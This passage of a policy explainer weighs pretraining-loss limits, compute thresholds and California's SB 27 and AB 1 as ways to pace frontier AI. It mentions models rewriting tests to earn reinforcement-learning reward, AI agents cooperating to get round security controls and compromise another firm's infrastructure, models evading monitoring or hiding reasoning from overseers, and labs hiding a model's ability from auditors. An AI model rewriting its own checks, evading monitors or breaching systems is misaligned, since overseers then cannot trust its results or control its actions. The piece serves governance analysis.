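If all four are true, labs can treat certain levels of loss as places to stop and check whether safety research has kept up.

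The second premise gives the proposal its biggest practical advantage. A lab can watch the loss during a run and stop early, whereas a limit on a finished model's abilities applies only once the model exists. Pachocki has since emphasized the fourth premise more. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a 7 December interview in which Pachocki said that AI might soon contribute a series of pretraining advances, leading to "dramatically faster progress on perplexity", even without automating all AI research. Pachocki's answer was to avoid training systems that people can't control.

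The third premise is the weakest because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach on a given text. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.65, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes 40% of what is left to learn. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes 5%. Without knowing the floor, we can't tell how far above it a limit of 0.68 would be.

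In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply that these uncertainties only make it harder to decide when to slow down, and that the right time is now because alignment, security and society are all unprepared. Their position is coherent, but it rests on a judgement about present risks. The loss curve alone gives no reason to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.60.

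OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Pachocki's post the most important thing the company had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. He connected the idea to the White House Accords, in which labs had agreed to establish safety standards. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several metrics, because on its own it misses at least half of what matters.

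### Why training-computation thresholds are losing their grip

Existing laws draw the line at the amount of computation used in training.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Developers report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
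| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | In force |
| California AB 1 | 10^25 | Tougher version of SB 53, with outside evaluators inside companies | Introduced in December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 | Limits on how large developers use computing and new models for research | Introduced in December 2026 |

Computation is a convenient basis for limits because a developer knows roughly how much a run will take before starting it. But in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were relying on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use.

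Better algorithms also weaken the thresholds. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Soon after that, a developer could train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold, though it would be no safer.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company later clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26. California's current threshold of 10^26 operations may therefore cover Anthropic's strongest models but miss others that were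 at the frontier when they came out.

The same day, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued that the 10^26 FLOP threshold had left an incident involving the software company Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes the incident as hundreds of AI agents working together to get round security controls and compromise another company's infrastructure. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient than theirs.

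Cutting the compute limit tenfold would help for a while, but perhaps not for long. Pretraining took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 7.2 × 10^24 for Reflection's Beam 2, so both are below even the lower limit until post-training is added. At the speed Arcee achieved with Trinity Large, about 5,200 chips could perform 10^25 operations in 100 days, and Reflection used more chips than that to pretrain Beam. backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing clusters. One such plan would let labs publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster powerful enough to exploit them, which would be wrong if small clusters are enough.

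A loss limit doesn't weaken in this way. If a better training recipe reaches a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the computation, the model may fall below a computation threshold, but a loss limit still covers it. This is presumably part of why Kaplan, despite the objections below, calls loss a far better measure of capability than total training computation. However, inspectors need access to a model to learn its loss, whereas they can estimate computation from outside by counting chips.

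### Gains that loss doesn't register

Kaplan's first objection is that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), if labs had agreed at the start of 2025 on a minimum loss of 0.89 on OpenAI's code, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

The best reply is that Pachocki never proposed using loss alone and named advances outside pretraining as a challenge for the plan. Larsen and colleagues treat the objection as a reason to add other limits rather than reject this one. They worry that a loss limit would draw attention away from the others, but they think a first real standard would more likely make further ones easier to agree on.

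They are less reassuring about post-training alone. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build even more capable AI despite the limit. If they are right, a limit on loss alone would come too late to prevent the outcome that worries Pachocki most.

### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan also objects that a lab could raise a model's measured loss without making the model less capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a capable model never writes the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite.

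A lab wouldn't have to go that far. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69 on a body of code in which one token in 200 contains a Z. The lab trains it to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a million, which makes the loss on each one 13.8. Averaged over all tokens, that adds about 0.07 and brings the loss to 0.76. Measured by loss, the model has moved from the range where Pachocki expects transformative abilities back to the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. A little fine-tuning would probably get it to produce Z again.

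An auditor would spot that trick quickly, but some changes are hard to classify. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. Such a model might do worse on the official test for reasons unrelated to cheating. Labs could also exploit the unclear boundary between pretraining and post-training. Arcee saved its TrueBase checkpoint before lowering the learning rate, so the checkpoint presumably has a higher loss than the finished base model from the same run. A lab could submit a checkpoint like that for testing and call all later training post-training.

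Kaplan accepts that developers can also game benchmark indexes such as Epoch's, but says doing so hurts them more than gaming pretraining loss. That seems right for a commercial product, since a lab that deliberately lowers its model's benchmark scores makes the model look worse to customers, who never see the base model.

Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch most serious cheating. The auditors would read the training code, inspect the data, and then train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company had hidden. In the letter Z example, this training would quickly bring the loss back down. Larsen and colleagues expect some gaming at first and would amend the standard as they learned of it. Mowshowitz worries about this objection more than the other two, and thinks the limits would work only if labs followed the spirit of the rules. The labs would also need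 to agree on who judges disputed cases, and Pachocki doesn't name anyone in his post.

### A push towards reinforcement learning

If labs can't lower pretraining loss any further, they will use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a programming environment checks only that a set of tests passes, a model that rewrites the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program, so training makes rewriting the tests more likely. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

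Mowshowitz agrees that more reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse, and would expect alignment to worsen even if a lab's alignment scores improved. Kaplan's alignment scores got worse, but Kaplan calls this only suggestive evidence.

One reply is that labs were already scaling up reinforcement learning even without a limit on loss. Reflection, for example, spent more chip time on reinforcement learning for Beam than on pretraining it. Pretraining can also make models less safe, if draganover is right that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for overseers to read. So it isn't clear that shifting computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning makes the finished model more dangerous. Still, a lab that had a large cluster but wasn't allowed to pretrain a better model would have to use the cluster for something else.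 A second limit, on the finished model's abilities, would reduce the incentive to use it for more reinforcement learning.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

The only numerical estimate comes from Ivanov's regression, in which open-weight reasoning models improved about half as fast at a fixed loss as they did overall. If the same holds at the leading labs, freezing loss would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The confidence interval runs from 35% to 75% of the current pace. Ivanov thinks halving the pace would be better than doing nothing and might be the right amount of slowing.

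There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Ivanov's data come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training, but under a limit all the talent and computing would go into post-training. OpenAI's pretraining loss also hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, yet its models gained 22 points on Anthropic's index in 11 months. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have prevented little of what OpenAI did in that period except GPT-4.5. However, the move to reasoning models was a one-off, and nobody knows whether post-training can produce another jump of that size.

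The estimate could also be too high, because open-weight developers can copy from stronger closed models. If every lab held its pretraining loss fixed, there would be fewer improvements to copy.

### Progress that waits behind the limit

Labs under a limit could keep developing better training methods without using them at full scale. Lorica lists this as one of the two main problems with limiting pretraining, alongside the push towards reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues call the stored-up progress an overhang. When the limit ends, or when one company breaks it, a single training run could deliver all the delayed improvement. Someone could also leak or steal the methods before then.

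If gw is right, the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 came from a two-year backlog of unused research. A deliberate two-year limit could end with a similarly steep fall at several companies in the same month.

Larsen and colleagues still think the delay would be worthwhile, because an overhang is harmful on net only if the later burst does more harm than the added time does good. Raising the limit in small steps would also spread out the burst. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

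### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more. According to 凤凰网科技, these are the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan suggests combining the measures with an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a lab that finishes training a model that advances the frontier would wait for some time before using it to develop stronger AI.

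The additions fill gaps. A limit on overall capability would have applied to o3. A test of whether a model can evade monitoring also comes closer than any loss figure to answering the question Pachocki wants settled before labs go further. But such tests come only after a lab has paid for post-training, and a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide that ability from testers.

The speed of AI research is the hardest of the three to turn into a limit. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks and still left a wide range of plausible answers, with much of the evidence redacted. This measure needs outside evaluators because it depends on records that only the lab holds. METR's experience suggests that they would need stronger rights to publish than METR had.

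Other proposals would limit how much computing companies use to make AI more capable, regardless of the stage of training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips and the job's purpose. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its computing to 20%, with 51% going to customers. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward such a limit. They would rather include some harmless work than wrongly exempt work that speeds up progress.

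This approach would slow pretraining, reinforcement learning and the search for better algorithms together, which a loss limit can't do. But it has its own overhang, because a company could move its chips back to research overnight, and it gives companies a reason to relabel research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that company logs alone could not reliably verify a slowdown, but think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

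### What a shared test would need

OpenAI and Anthropic can each promise not to train a model whose loss on the company's own code is below a certain level. But nobody could tell whether the two promises were equally strict, so a limit that covers both companies has to be measured on the same test.

All labs' models have to be tested on the same text, which the labs must not see in advance. The text has to be newer than every model's training data or come from private sources. It should include prose, mathematics and several kinds of code, so that a lab can't pass or fail because of its training mix. Web pages from 2026 are a poor choice because so many contain AI-written text. A model probably predicts text written by models in its own family more accurately. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble suitable text fairly easily.

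The organisers would also have to replace the text from time to time, and a new text may be easier or harder than the last. They could correct for this by running the same few open-weight models on both. If those models' loss is 3% lower on the new text, the organisers would lower the limit by about 3%.

A limit based on pretraining loss would need a unit that allows for different tokenizers. Bits per byte is the obvious choice, though it still has flaws. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers across 19 open-weight models, so the calculation is no obstacle.

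A limit based on loss would require a precise test, because loss falls slowly as computation is added. In Magic's runs, a 1% difference in loss corresponded to roughly 30% to 80% more computation. A 1% error in the test would give one lab a large advantage over another following the same rule.

An auditor would need access to the model's weights, because most commercial interfaces don't let users measure loss. Sending the secret text to the lab's servers would risk exposing it, so the auditor would probably work on an isolated machine inside the lab. The auditor would also need the training records, to confirm that the tested checkpoint is the one the lab post-trains, and enough computing power to check for hidden ability with a short training run.

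Under such a system, the auditor could announce only whether each model was within the limit, so labs would not have to publish their losses. This would reveal less to competitors than the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic have already released.

### The California bills

As of 9 December 2026, no lab seems to have adopted a limit based on pretraining loss. Legislators acted first, but they proposed other measures. On 7 December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes as a plan for "speed limits".

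*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of computing that a company may use for frontier AI research, if the company spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and has trained a model with over 10^25 operations. The second is a waiting period like Amodei's. For a time after last changing a model's weights, such a company could not use the model to advance AI research, though it could test it, sell access to it or use it for safety work. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage or the length of the wait.

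Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they think that exempting models trained below the 10^25 line could undo much of the bill's effect. A new model trained just below the line might already be better than the older, larger models that a company could use after the waiting period, and the company could then do its research with the new model. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also criticise the verification schedule, because independent checks of companies' computing reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

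From July 2027, the bill would let California's Office of Emergency Services limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this power could extend to absolute limits on capability. In that case, the agency might be able to adopt a limit based on pretraining loss if someone built a reliable test. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same day, could help with the testing by placing evaluators inside the companies.

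Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that regulators would apply it badly or too aggressively. Congress could also override the bills. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, would block state rules on AI model development for three years.
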